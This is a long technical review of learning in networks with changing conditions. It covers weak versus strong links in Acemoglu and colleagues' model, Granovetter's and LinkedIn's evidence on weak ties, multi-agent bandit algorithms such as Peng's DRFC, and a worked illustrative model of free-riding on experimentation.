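All these results would be different if an agent could recognise a change from her own payoff. For simplicity, a proof about forward-looking agents in the May 2024 version of the working paper sets the better payoff to 1 and the worse to 0. If agents could see these payoffs and knew that no others were possible, they would notice every change immediately. Welfare would then be 1, with or without links, unless conformity payoffs kept agents from switching.

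Complete information about only one of the actions helps much less. Suppose the local seed always yields 5 units, while the heat-tolerant seed yields 4 in cool spells and 6 in warm ones. Farmers who plant the heat-tolerant seed notice at once when a warm spell ends, and go back to the local seed. But they can't learn from the local seed's harvest when the next warm spell begins, so they still have to wait for a tremble. They plant the better seed throughout every cool spell, but in warm spells only a share ε/(ε + λ/2) of the time, which is about 2% for λ = 1 and ε = 0.01. Their welfare rises only from 0.505 to 0.51.

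Partial information about both seeds can help much more if it differs from farm to farm. Suppose nobody trembles, but each farm that plants the worse seed has an unmistakable crop failure at a rate of 0.01, independently of the others. The first failure corrects every farmer within reach of strong links, just as a tremble would, so close links now help the group notice changes. The welfare figures in the table for different numbers of agents apply here too. A lone farmer is right 50.5% of the time, and 1,000 farmers joined by strong links are right 95.5% of the time.

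Engineers find the same advantage in networks of sensors whose own readings reveal a change. In *Distributed Bayesian Quickest Change Detection in Sensor Networks via Two-layer Large Deviation* (2015), the Kullback–Leibler number measures how much evidence of a change one sensor's reading provides on average. When a central computer receives all the readings, these numbers add up, so ten equally good sensors provide ten times as much evidence as one. Without a central computer, sensors that exchange information with one another still do better than isolated ones.

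Even weak evidence can overturn an old belief. Suppose a farmer has heard nothing for 100 periods at λ = 0.02, so she puts the probability that the local seed is better at 0.57. She then starts recording her harvests. If the local seed has a good harvest 60% of the time when it is the better seed and 40% of the time when it is the worse one, a single poor harvest lowers that probability to 0.47, and she switches seeds.

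A farmer with strong links also sees her neighbours' payoffs, which the farmers in Lévy and colleagues' model could not see. Weak evidence from many farms can therefore accumulate, but only if their harvests vary independently. If one drought ruins the crop on all 1,000 farms, the farmers learn no more from it than a single farmer would.

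## Which mix of strong and weak links adapts best

When agents cannot detect a change from their own payoffs, a weak link preserves useful disagreement that a strong link would remove. In a pair of agents, however, the weak link slightly lowered welfare. Whether it raises welfare in a larger network depends on how many agents each piece of news reaches and how often news arrives.

### What one activation can do

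Acemoglu and colleagues use a single random clock, with rate γ, for all the weak links, and each tick activates one of them. Adding weak links therefore changes who gets news but not how often it arrives. With λ = 1 and γ = 3, about three links activate between one redraw and the next, whether the network has ten weak links or ten thousand. A used link is ready again immediately if the recovery rate φ is very large, and works only once if φ is close to zero.

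An island is a group of agents joined by strong links, with only weak links to anyone outside. If conformity payoffs are small enough (τ at most 1/d_max), an agent who learns through a weak link that the other action is better switches, and the rest of her island follows at once, so each such activation of a weak link corrects exactly one island.

This limits what weak links can achieve. Each redraw is a fair coin toss, so just after it every island has the better action with probability 1/2. An island can improve on that before the next redraw only if news reaches it. With 10,000 islands and seven activations per redraw, the average island has the better action at most about 50.07% of the time, apart from the effect of trembles, however the links are arranged. The average agent can still do much better if most agents are on an island that nearly always gets the news.

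Islands of equal size do not raise welfare. Suppose there are ten islands and links can be reused immediately. While the state stays the same, each activation moves one more island to the better action. When the state changes, the right and wrong islands swap roles, so seven right islands become three. In the long run, as long as the islands disagree, every number of right islands from one to nine is equally likely, so on average half are right. Welfare then follows the same formula as for the weakly linked pair, and is lower than if strong links joined the islands.

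This contradicts an example that Acemoglu and colleagues added in the May 2024 version of their paper. They compare k equal clusters joined by weak links with the same clusters joined by strong links, and conclude that the weak links do better when k is large. They calculate the weak links' gain over a coin toss as roughly γ/(γ + λ), the chance that a link activates before the next redraw. But one activation corrects only one of the k clusters, and that fraction approaches zero as k grows.

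### An upper limit for islands

For islands of any size, the paper gives an upper limit on welfare. Let q = ε/(λ + ε), as before, be the chance that a tremble comes before the next redraw. Let p be the chance that a network whose agents disagree just before one redraw has everybody right just before the next. The share of redraws at which agents disagree is then

M = q/(q + 2p).

This follows from balancing the moves in and out of disagreement. A network in full agreement becomes split if the redraw makes its common action the worse one and somebody then trembles, which has probability q/2. A split network returns to agreement with probability p, so (1 − M)q/2 must equal Mp. Rearranged, the paper's limit is

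welfare ≤ (1 − M)(1 + q)/2 + M(1/2 + s).

The first term covers the times when everyone agrees, and is the familiar result for a network without weak links. The second covers the times when they disagree. It starts from the half who are right by luck after a redraw and adds s, the share of all agents on the largest islands. The number of islands counted in s is γ/λ, rounded up, as if each activation always informed the largest uninformed island.

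The upper limit is loose mainly because some of those islands would have been right anyway. With ten equal islands and three activations per redraw, the last bracketed term is 0.8, while the true value is 0.5 if links can be reused immediately. With ten activations, the term is 1.5, even though the fraction of agents who are right cannot exceed 1.

The formula is more useful for showing how long disagreement has to last. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, agents disagree only 1% of the time if p is 0.5, but 83% of the time if p is 0.001. If p stays fixed as trembles become rarer, M falls to zero and the limit falls to 1/2. A network that regains agreement easily has to wait for a tremble each time, so weak links help a lot only if p is much smaller than q.

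### Why a star does best

According to the paper's main theorem, the best network is a star whose core is one large island of strongly linked agents. Every other agent has only one link, a weak one to the core. For any network, there is a star of this kind with the same number of agents that does at least as well, in the limit where trembles become very rare and used links either recover at once (φ → ∞) or never recover (φ → 0).

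The proof for links that recover at once compares networks with the same number of islands. Since each activation corrects exactly one island, the number of right islands has the same long-run distribution in all of these networks, however the links are arranged. Welfare depends only on which islands are right and how many agents live on them. Moving all but one agent from each of the other islands to the island that is right most often raises average welfare, because the agents who move are then right more often.

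The remaining choice is where to place the weak links. Suppose the core is wrong and some outer agents are right. In a star, every link that can activate joins the core to an agent who disagrees with it, so the next activation corrects the core. In any other arrangement, the next activation might connect two outer agents and leave the core wrong.

Stars can also help when the state is fixed, for a different reason. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) considers agents who choose one after another, each with a private signal. If only one agent sees the others' choices, the others choose independently, which prevents a cascade. In Acemoglu and colleagues' star, by contrast, the outer agents matter because their information is out of date in different ways.

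### Neither too slow nor too fast

How well the core does can be worked out exactly if used links are ready again at once, nearly all trembles happen in the core, and trembles during a disagreement are ignored. Let L be the number of outer agents. The chance p is then γ/(λL), and the core is right with probability

1/2 + (1/2) × [(1 − M) × ε/(λ + ε) + M × γ/(λ + γ)].

Each fraction in the bracket is the chance that news arrives before the next redraw. Any activation will bring news if agents disagree, but only a tremble can if they all agree. The table gives the results for 10,000 outer agents, λ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

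| Activations per redraw (γ/λ) | Share of time agents disagree | Share of time the core is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 55% |
| 1 | 98% | 75% |
| 7 | 88% | 88% |
| 100 | 33% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 53% |

If links are too slow, the core rarely hears from the many dissenters before the state changes again. Links that are too fast let the core learn of a change almost immediately, but it then converts the outer agents one after another until nobody disagrees, so the next change goes unnoticed until someone trembles. The best rate is about √(λεL/2), which grows with the square root of L, the number of outer agents. With only 100 outer agents, the core is right just 59% of the time even at the best rate.

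*Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025) describes a similar tension in a model of group foraging. The distance over which foragers learn from one another determines how long they stay diverse, and densely connected foragers all exploit the same places at once.

### Letting used links rest

Fast links cause trouble largely because links activate only between agents who differ. Even if just ten of the 10,000 outer agents still take the other action while the core is right, each tick converts one of those ten. If ticks fell on links at random, only one in 1,000 would reach a dissenter, and small minorities would survive much longer.

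By a rough calculation, random ticks would leave the core right 99% of the time at 100 activations per redraw, instead of 67%. At one activation per redraw, they would lower the figure from 75% to 67%, because half of the ticks that could have corrected the core would be wasted. With random ticks, fast links would do harm only if they reached each outer agent about as often as the state is redrawn, which would take thousands of activations per redraw here.

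The proof that the star is best relies on the same rule. If ticks were random, the number of useful activations would depend on how many links joined agents who differ, and so on the shape of the network. Networks with the same number of islands would no longer have the same distribution of right islands, so the proof would not hold, although the star might still be best.

Acemoglu and colleagues introduce the waiting time after each use to protect diversity, because without it an agent who has just trembled and informed the others is likely to be picked again soon and return to the action the others are taking. If each used link waits separately, for ten periods on average (φ = 0.1), and γ = 100, an outer agent who has just switched keeps her new action through about five changes of state. At almost any moment, hundreds of outer agents take each action, and the core is right roughly 99%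 of the time.

These are the rates that the paper's proof would use for 10,000 outer agents. For a star with m islands, the proof sets γ proportional to √m × λ and φ proportional to λ/m^(1/4). As m grows, activations become very frequent compared with redraws, while each link recovers slowly. By the second part of the theorem, welfare then approaches 1, provided that the total population grows faster than m, so that the outer agents' share shrinks to zero.

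The brief proof of this part includes an argument that an activation will come between almost any two redraws, but it simply assumes that some outer agent will have the better action to pass on. The calculation above suggests that this assumption is right if links rest after use. If links were ready again immediately, the same formula for γ would require about 100 million outer agents to keep the core right 99% of the time.

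The theorem proves that the star is best when links recover at once or never, but its result that welfare approaches 1 applies to links that recover slowly. If the number of agents is fixed and links recover at once, welfare falls to 1/2 in every network as trembles vanish, so the star's advantage vanishes too.

### What the outer agents give up

In the best row of the table, the core is right 88% of the time and the outer agents only about 50%. With 10,000 outer agents and seven activations per redraw, each outer agent gets news about once in 1,400 redraws, so outer agents nearly always act on news too old to be useful. They still help the core because their actions are effectively random, which means about half of them take the better action, and the core needs to hear from only one of that half.

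When the core is large, the population average doesn't show how poorly the outer agents do. With a core of 90,000 members, the whole population is right about 85% of the time. In the theorem's limit, the outer agents' payoff stays near that of a coin toss, but they become too small a share of the population to affect the average. They also receive no conformity payoffs because they have no strong neighbours, and the welfare measure doesn't include those payoffs.

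An outer agent would therefore want to form a strong link to the core if she could, since she would be right 88% of the time instead of 50%, and her move would hardly harm anyone else. But if every outer agent did the same, the network would have only strong links and everyone would be right 50.5% of the time. The agents would be free-riding through their choice of links instead of their actions. Links are fixed in the model, so it does not show whether a star would last if agents could choose their neighbours.

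Some older evidence suggests that people at the edge of a network are the first to do unusual things. Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, cites a study by Becker of new public health programmes. Well-connected officials were the first to adopt programmes that seemed safe, but marginal officials were the first to adopt those that seemed risky, apparently because central figures had more of a reputation to protect. At a textile plant where workers blamed an illness on bites from an insect that did not exist, the first to report symptoms were people whom almost no one named as a friend.

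This fits the model's conformity payoffs, since an agent with few strong neighbours loses little by standing out. But Becker's marginal officials chose to try something new, while the star's outer agents mostly keep doing what they were doing.

### Agents who look ahead

All of this assumes myopic agents. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their results to agents who decide at random moments, once per period on average, and weight the payoff from each later decision by a further factor of β. They state that nobody experiments, and that all the earlier theorems still hold, if

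β < τd_min/(2 + τd_max),

where d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest numbers of strong neighbours. An agent who experiments gives up the conformity payoff from at least d_min neighbours, and the theorem compares this loss with the most she could gain later.

The condition is very restrictive. Strongly linked agents are sure to act together only if τ ≤ 1/d_max. Then τd_min ≤ τd_max ≤ 1, so the bound is at most 1/3, which means agents must care at most a third as much about their next decision as about the present one. If there are no conformity payoffs, the bound is zero.

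d_min is also 0 for the star, because the outer agents have no strong neighbours, so the condition does not cover any agent who gives the future positive weight. The theorem's claim that the earlier results carry over therefore fails for the network that the paper recommends. The 2024 version has the same theorem and proof, and still counts only strong links in d_min.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that strong conformity can raise the bound close to 1. Their proof does not support this. It requires τd_min to exceed β(1 + τd_max)/(1 − β), which gives

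β < τd_min/(1 + τd_max + τd_min).

This implies the published bound only when τd_min is at most 1. If every agent has the same number of strong neighbours and τ is very large, the published bound approaches 1, but the bound from the proof approaches 1/2. The conclusion probably holds in that case for a simpler reason, which is that an agent who would conform even if she knew the other action was better would not act on that knowledge. But in such a network everybody keeps the first action forever, and welfare is 1/2.

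Outer agents with even a little patience would probably experiment. Suppose that λ = 0.02 and that an outer agent gives her next decision only a tenth of the weight of the present one (β = 0.1). After about 150 periods without news, one trial is better for her than never trying again. With β = 0.9, this happens after about 12 periods. Her only link rarely brings news, so she has little reason to wait for others.

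Such trials could change how the networks compare. If 10,000 outer agents each ran one trial every 150 periods, they would run about 67 per period, compared with one tremble every 100 periods. The core would no longer depend on leftover disagreement to discover changes, and the outer agents would be right more often. Patient agents might also do better than a coin toss in a network with only strong links, although each would prefer that someone else run the trial. How much they would experiment there is unknown.

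Acemoglu and colleagues leave this problem open. They propose combining their model with the theory of experimentation on networks, so that agents experiment but ignore part of the benefit to others. They also suggest letting agents have different preferences, which would create diversity without mistakes or slow links. No published work seems to have solved either problem. The economics index IDEAS lists only one later paper that cites their paper, a 2025 study of how dialect affects the use of online government services.

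### Evidence on weak links

The idea that weak links carry valuable news is much older than this model. Granovetter measured the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, their emotional closeness, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. If Ada has strong ties to both Ben and Cleo, those two will probably meet and form at least a weak tie. If this always happens, a strong tie can be a bridge, the only route between two people, only when neither has another strong tie. In a network of any size, nearly all bridges must therefore be weak ties, and news that travels only along strong ties tends to stay within a few cliques.

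*The Strength of Weak Ties* reports a survey of professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Among those who found their job through a contact, 16.7% had been seeing that person often, 55.6% occasionally and 27.8% rarely. These figures show that people get useful news from contacts they seldom see, but they don't establish that a weak tie is more useful than a strong one, because people have different numbers of each and the survey did not assign ties at random.

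Experiments on LinkedIn came closer to doing so. The site randomly varied which new contacts it recommended to about 20 million members, so that some formed more weak ties than others. Bojinov, Rajkumar and colleagues (2023), in *Which Connections Really Help You Find a Job?*, report that moderately weak ties helped people most in finding a new job. When strength meant the number of contacts two people shared, the benefit rose up to about ten and then fell.

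This inverted U only superficially resembles Acemoglu and colleagues' result that weak links should be neither too fast nor too slow, though they see the two as consistent. The number of shared contacts describes where a tie sits in the network, while γ describes how often news crosses it. The closest measure to γ in the experiments is how often two people exchanged messages, and by that measure the weakest ties helped most, with no inverted U.

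The proposed explanations differ too. Bojinov and colleagues suggest that a moderately weak contact knows people and openings you don't, but has enough in common with you for that information to be useful. In the model, any activated link between agents who differ is equally informative, and slowness helps by keeping other agents in disagreement. An individual job seeker could benefit from weak ties even if those ties did nothing to preserve diversity across the network.

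A job opening also differs from a hidden state because it suits only some people and is gone once someone takes it. The LinkedIn experiments measured whether members found jobs, not how quickly a whole group abandoned an action that was no longer the best. To test the model directly, an experimenter could give several groups the same changing state, randomly vary how often news passes between their subgroups, and measure how long each group takes to switch actions.

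## Cooperating algorithms that share rewards over a network

An engineer who programs a group of robots or servers does not have to worry about free-riding, because they all follow the one rule she writes. She is in the planner's position, except that no agent sees everyone's results. She still has to decide how the agents divide the experiments and share what they find. Computer scientists call this the multi-agent multi-armed bandit problem and usually measure group regret, the sum of all the agents' losses.

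### The cost of learning and the cost of poor connections

Suppose first that average rewards are fixed and that one option is better than another by Δ. Over T rounds, an agent working alone needs about log T/Δ² trials of the worse option to rule it out. Each trial lowers her expected reward by Δ, so she loses about log T/Δ. N agents who learn separately lose N times as much in total. If they could share every result immediately, the group would need only as many trials as a single agent and would lose about log T/Δ in total.

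Agents can come close to this by gossiping, where each agent repeatedly averages its estimates with those of its neighbours. *Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard with first formulating the problem in 2016 and solving it this way. In 2019, Martínez-Rubio, Kanade and Rebeschini reduced group regret to that of one agent with all the data, plus a term for how slowly averaging spreads information through the network. In both cases all agents face the same rewards, so each could find the best option alone, but more slowly.

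Liu and colleagues let rewards differ between agents. The aim is now to find the option with the highest average reward across the whole group, and an agent who never heard from the others might never find it. Links are also unreliable, and each works in any given round with probability p. Every agent tries the remaining options equally often, gossips its estimates, and drops an option once another beats it by more than a margin of error. It also drops any option that a neighbour has dropped. The margin allows both for chance variation in rewards and for news that has not yet arrived. With K options, group regret is at most of the order of

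Σ log T/Δₖ + N² log T/(pa) + KN² log T/p,

where the sum runs over the worse options and Δₖ is the amount by which option k falls short of the best. The number a is the network's algebraic connectivity, which is low when the network has bottlenecks. It equals N in a complete network and shrinks in proportion to 1/N in a square grid.

The sum is the loss from learning, and no reasonable algorithm can give it a lower order of growth in the long run. The other two terms are the loss from poor connectivity, and they can be much larger. For example, if 16 agents choose between two options for 10,000 rounds, with a gap of 0.1, p = 1/2 and all constants set to 1, the loss from learning is 92. Poor connectivity adds about 900 in a complete network (for which Liu and colleagues prove a tighter limit) and 17,000 in a four-by-four grid. The agents would lose only 16,000 by using the worse option every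 time, so for the grid the formula is informative only over longer runs.

Liu and colleagues give a rough argument, but no proof, that a ring network cannot avoid the regret caused by limited connectivity. Information takes about N/p rounds to reach everyone on the ring, and N agents lose payoff while they wait, so the group should lose on the order of N²/p. In their simulations, regret fell as links worked more often and was lowest on the complete network.

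Agents often resemble one another, which reduces how much each needs to explore. Xu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits on Stochastic Block Models*, study agents who fall into clusters with identical rewards, and prove a bound on regret that depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of agents. An engineer may also need to keep exploration from reducing rewards too much in any round. Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, require expected reward in every round to stay above a fixed share of what a known policy would earn. They find that this constraint adds little to regret in the long run.

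### Giving the hub more to try

A common rule can leave the experimenting to the wrong agents even when nobody is selfish. Under this rule, each agent chooses the option with the highest sum of estimated reward and an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as she sees more results for that option. The agent at the centre of a star network sees many results, so she soon settles on the option that looks best. The outer agents then hear from her mostly about that option and have to try the others themselves.

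Madhushani and Leonard (2020), in *Heterogeneous Explore-Exploit Strategies on Multi-Star Networks*, correct this by making central agents explore more. Their networks have one or more centres, all linked to one another, and each centre has its own outer agents. In each round, an agent broadcasts her choice and reward with probability p. The new rule multiplies a centre's uncertainty bonus by √(1 + α), where

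α = p^(1−p) × (d − d′)/d.

Here d is the number of neighbours the centre has, and d′ is the average number of neighbours its neighbours have. With 36 agents, two centres and p = 0.8, d is 18 and d′ is about 1.9, so α is 0.85 and the bonus is 36% larger.

In simulations of this network with ten options, the centres' regret rose, but the 34 outer agents gained enough for group regret to fall. The simulations also showed that better communication can hurt a group whose members all follow the same rule. As p rose through intermediate values, the centres explored less, their broadcasts became less useful, and group regret increased. The new rule reduced this effect.

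The theoretical support is weaker because Madhushani and Leonard compare upper bounds on regret under the two rules, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee lower regret. When p times the number of outer agents per centre exceeds 1, the parts of the two bounds that grow with time are identical. They note that an existing method in which some agents copy better-connected leaders does better than theirs if every message arrives.

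*Distributed Cooperative Decision Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits* (2020) found that in some simulated networks, the number of links each agent had did not predict which agents would have the lowest regret, while an index called explore-exploit centrality ranked them correctly. When the options' rewards were far apart, another measure of centrality sometimes worked better.

### Forgetting and restarting

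When rewards can change, the agents also have to discard old results. They can do this gradually, as 12 simulated agents do in *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), or restart when they detect a change. Cheng and Maghsudi (2023), in *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit*, use restarts for rewards that change abruptly and in the same way for every agent. Each agent runs a change detector on its own and its neighbours' results, and tries every option now and then so that the detector has data. Neighbours decide by majority vote whether to restart, which filters out false alarms. Their proven upper bound on group regret is proportional to the number of agents, so it does not show that pooling results saves trials, although cooperation did improve results in their experiments.

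Restarting makes sense here because a change that affects one agent affects them all. When conditions vary by location, a local change may not affect the group's best choice.

### Local changes that cancel

Peng (2026), in *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits*, illustrates this with two agents whose rewards move in opposite directions. Suppose farms A and B must plant the same seed, perhaps because they buy it together, and local conditions alternate between two phases. The average yields in the table are invented to fit Peng's construction.

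| | Farm A | Farm B | Average of both farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: seed 1 / seed 2 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.5 |
| Phase 2: seed 1 / seed 2 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.5 |

The better seed changes on both farms with every new phase, but seed 1 is always the better common choice. If each phase lasts 100 rounds, the better seed on each farm changes 99 times in a run of 10,000 rounds. Farms that restarted learning after every change would relearn the same common choice 99 times.

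The example depends on the farms having to choose the same seed. If each could plant whichever seed was better locally, they would average 0.75 instead of 0.6. Peng measures regret against the best common option, so the results apply to groups that need a single decision.

### Scan, certify and switch

Peng's algorithm, Decision-Relevant Fresh Comparison (DRFC), ignores local changes and tests only the common choice. The agents first scan all the options to pick a candidate, which they all then exploit. They repeat the scan every M rounds, using only results from the current scan. In each block of a scan, every agent tries each remaining option h times, in its own random order. All agents run the same number of trials, because an agent that ran more would pull the average towards its own conditions. The random order prevents a trend during the scan from favouring options tried first or last.

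The agents pass these results through the network, labelling each with its source so that no agent counts it twice. They drop an option when another has a better average result by more than a margin of error. After B blocks, this margin is proportional to 1/√(NhB), so doubling the number of agents halves the number of trials each agent needs. If only one option remains and it is not the current candidate, the agents switch to it and wait until the news has reached every agent. If the scan runs out of time, they keep the current candidate.

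Let D be the number of rounds that news needs to reach everyone, H the longest scan allowed and S the number of times the best common option changes. With high probability, and apart from logarithmic factors, group regret is at most of the order of

NK(h + D)T/M + Σ(1 + L/M)C + NS(M + H + D).

The sum runs over the stretches between changes in the best common option. L is the length of a stretch, and C is the cost of telling the options apart, which is Σ 1/Δₖ if the gaps stay constant. The first term is the basic cost of regular scans. The last is the loss after each real change, while the agents wait for the next scan, complete it and spread the result. The number of local changes does not appear anywhere. (One step of the printed proof assumes that the best common option leads at every agent, which the two farms contradict, but averaging over the agents first repairs it.)

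If we ignore C and all constants, the best interval M between scans is √(K(h + D)T/S). It grows with the square root of the average time between real changes, as it does for a lone agent who does not discount the future. With two options, h = 6, D = 4 and a change every 2,000 rounds, the agents should scan about every 200 rounds. If real changes occur at a steady rate, group regret still grows in proportion to T, as a single agent's regret does.

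The guarantee requires every gap between real changes to last at least M + 2H + D rounds. A Markov-switching state does not satisfy this, because some gaps are very short. Even if the required minimum were only a tenth of the average gap, about one gap in ten would be too short. The algorithm can still run in such an environment, but the guarantee does not apply.

### Cheaper checks and unavoidable costs

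A variant called DRFC-Probe replaces the regular scans with smaller tests of all the options. It starts a full scan only if a test suggests that another option may have overtaken the candidate. If the tests never raise a false alarm, the limit becomes

NKh′T/M + ΣC + NS(d + D),

where h′ is the number of trials per option in each agent's test and d is the longest delay before a test reveals a change. The agents now need only one full scan per real change. However, a test that reliably avoids false alarms needs of the order of log T/(NΔ²) trials per agent and option, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and any other. A full scan needs the same order, so the saving may be modest. Smaller tests cost less, but their false alarms set off unnecessary scans.

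Peng also proves that some loss is unavoidable. After each real change, the group has to try each worse option about 1/Δ² times in total, losing Δ each time. Any algorithm that reliably keeps its use of worse options low must therefore lose at least on the order of S(K − 1)/Δ, even if a central computer sees all the data.

The other unavoidable loss comes from distance. Peng considers a network shaped like a broom, with a line of agents as the handle and a cluster at one end. The agent at the tip of the handle learns the new best option immediately, but at least half of all agents are D steps away. Until the information reaches them, they often choose wrongly, so the group loses at least on the order of NSDΔ. This bound holds only if the gap Δ is at most 1/(8√(ND)), since with a larger gap the distant agents could identify the best option from their own trials. For 100 agents and D = 10,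 the gap cannot exceed 0.004.

With gaps this small, learning which option is best is a bigger problem than delay. Going by the constants in Peng's proofs, the lower bound for distance is always less than a tenth of the one for learning. The distance bound shows that delay causes some loss by itself, but it does not raise the combined lower bound.

### What the experiments found

In simulations where the best common option never changed, DRFC had an average regret of 180 after 249 local changes, compared with 18,016 and 18,992 for two methods that restart after local changes. Peng designed this test around the kind of change that misleads such methods. The differences were much smaller in a replay of film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with 12 groups of users as agents and five genres as options.

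| Method | Regret after 29 local changes |
|---|---|
| Restart after every local change | 1,009 |
| DRFC | 950 |
| Restart when a change detector raises an alarm | 894 |
| Sliding window over the network's average rewards | 852 |
| DRFC-Probe | 818 |

In simulations where the best common option did change, with 600 rounds between changes, DRFC's regret rose from 845 with one change to 2,414 with four, about 520 for each additional change. DRFC responded slowly when connections were poor. The average delay after a change fell from 1,667 rounds to about 200 as the chance of a link working in a given round rose from 25% to 85%. On a line of 12 agents, news almost never reached everyone, because a single broken link was enough to stop it.

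DRFC can also mistake a temporary dip for a lasting change. In another MovieLens replay, the genre with the best average over the whole run fell behind in half of the time intervals, and a version of DRFC made about ten false switches per run. Peng's remedy, DRFC-Seq, averages results over a sliding window long enough to cover a whole cycle. It made no false switches and had a regret of 2,710, compared with 3,053 to 3,868 for three rival change detectors. This test measured regret against the best fixed genre for the whole run, which suits a method that ignores dips.

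DRFC-Seq made no switches in that replay, so the result does not show whether it could have detected a real change of that size. In a separate test with a gap of 0.1, it detected every real change but took about 5,000 to 7,000 rounds, compared with about 300 for the fastest competing algorithm.

Some delay of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose the better option falls behind for half of every cycle. At the start of each dip, the results look exactly as they would after a lasting change, so a method that reliably responds to lasting changes within half a cycle will also respond to the dips. An engineer has to decide how long a change must last before the group should act on it.

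### Whether selfish agents would follow the plan

All these algorithms assume that agents make the trials assigned to them and report the results honestly. Suppose that each of 12 farmers is assigned 50 trials of the worse seed in a scan, at an average loss of 0.1 per trial. A farmer who skips her share avoids a loss of 5 units, while the group's margin of error grows by only about 4%. Peng shows that the comparison remains unbiased if agents miss scans at random. But if farmers skipped trials because they expected to lose more than the others, the average would be biased towards the conditions of those who stayed.

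A farmer may also want to change the group's decision. In phase 1 of the earlier example, farm B earns 0.4 from seed 1, the common choice, and would earn 0.7 from seed 2. If farm B falsely reported yields of 0.2 for seed 1 and 0.8 for seed 2, the averages would become 0.5 and 0.55, and both farms would switch to seed 2. Farm B would gain 0.3 per round and farm A would lose 0.5. Unlike the incentive to free-ride, this incentive to mislead the others would remain even if trials were free.

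An agent's position in the network creates a further conflict. Madhushani and Leonard have the best-connected agents explore more for the benefit of the rest, although this raises the explorers' own regret. In the star network that Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn studied, where agents chose for themselves, the central agent did not experiment before others had succeeded.

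## Who should experiment and how often: a worked calculation

This section uses a small model to compare what agents in several networks choose for themselves with what a planner would order. The model is a made-up illustration, not a published result, and it is a first-order approximation that works best when the hidden state rarely switches.

The hidden state flips at rate f = 0.01, or once every 100 periods on average. An experiment costs 1 and reveals the state. An agent who takes the wrong action loses 1 per period. She experiments at random moments, at rate x, and sees experiments at a total rate of X, her own included. After a flip she takes the wrong action until she next sees an experiment, which takes 1/X periods on average. Since flips arrive at rate f, being wrong costs her f/X per period, and her total loss per period is

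x + f/X.

### The square-root rule

For an agent on her own, X equals x. Experimenting more raises the first term and lowers the second, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at x = √f. With f = 0.01, she experiments at rate 0.1, or once every ten periods on average, and loses 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.20 per period. If the state flips four times as often, she experiments only twice as often. If she loses k per experiment instead of 1, her best rate is √(f/k).

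The formula leaves out the chance that the state flips back before she notices. It also counts a full unit of loss for every experiment, although trying the other seed loses her less on average as the last news gets older. With both corrections her loss is (x² + f)/(x + 2f). At f = 0.01, her best rate is then 0.082 and her loss is 0.164. The simple formula's figures are therefore about a fifth too high at f = 0.01, and about 2% too high at f = 0.0001.

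Like the lone player in Squintani and Välimäki's game, the agent would do better to experiment at regular intervals than at random times. Here the interval would be √(2/f) periods (about 14), with a loss of 0.14. But random timing is easier to analyze when several agents are experimenting.

### Ten agents who share everything

In a complete network of ten, an agent gains from experimenting more only while f/X² is above 1, that is, while the total rate X is below √f. The total rate in equilibrium is therefore still 0.1, so ten agents together experiment as much as one would alone, as in Keller and colleagues' game with a fixed state. If they share the work equally, each experiments at rate 0.01 and loses 0.11.

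These agents do gain something from one another, unlike Rogers' copiers and learners, because each can experiment less when she sees others' experiments.

A planner who counts the benefit to all ten agents chooses the total experimentation rate X to minimise X + 10f/X. This gives X = √(10f) = 0.316 and a loss of 0.063 per agent. With n agents, the planner's loss per agent is 2√(f/n), which keeps falling as the group grows, whereas the equilibrium loss per agent never falls below √f = 0.1.

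The equilibrium fixes the total rate of experimentation but not how the agents divide it. One agent could run all the experiments and lose 0.20, while the other nine lose 0.10 each. A small difference in cost is enough to determine who experiments. If one agent's experiments cost 0.9 instead of 1, she wants a total rate of 0.105, and at that rate nobody else has a reason to experiment, so she runs all the experiments herself.

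### Local public goods

When results reach only direct neighbours, the agents are playing a public goods game on a network. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, found that every social network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and others free-ride. In the version that *Games Played on Networks* (2015) restates, an agent benefits from the sum of her own and her neighbours' contributions but bears only the cost of her own. She wants that sum to reach the level at which marginal benefit equals marginal cost, which in the present model is √f, or 0.1. If her neighbours experiment at a total rate below 0.1, she makes up the difference, and otherwise she does not experiment.

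Any maximal independent set of agents therefore gives an equilibrium. In such a set, no two agents are linked, and everyone outside it is linked to at least one member. If each member experiments at rate 0.1 and nobody else experiments, no agent gains by changing its rate. The table shows equilibria of this kind for ten agents, along with those in which all ten experiment at the same rate.

| Network and experimenters | Total rate in equilibrium | Average loss in equilibrium | Total rate under the planner | Average loss under the planner |
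|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 1.00 | 0.200 | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| Complete, any split | 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.32 | 0.063 |
| Ring, all equally | 0.33 | 0.133 | 0.58 | 0.115 |
| Ring, every second agent | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.58 | 0.115 |
| Star, hub only | 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.32 | 0.063 |
| Star, nine leaves only | 0.90 | 0.181 | 0.32 | 0.063 |

In the ring, each agent sees her own experiments and those of two neighbours. If all ten experiment at the same rate x, then 3x = 0.1, so each experiments at rate 0.033 and loses 0.133. The planner would have each agent experiment at rate √(f/3) = 0.058. Free-riding does less damage here than in the complete network, because each experiment benefits only two other agents.

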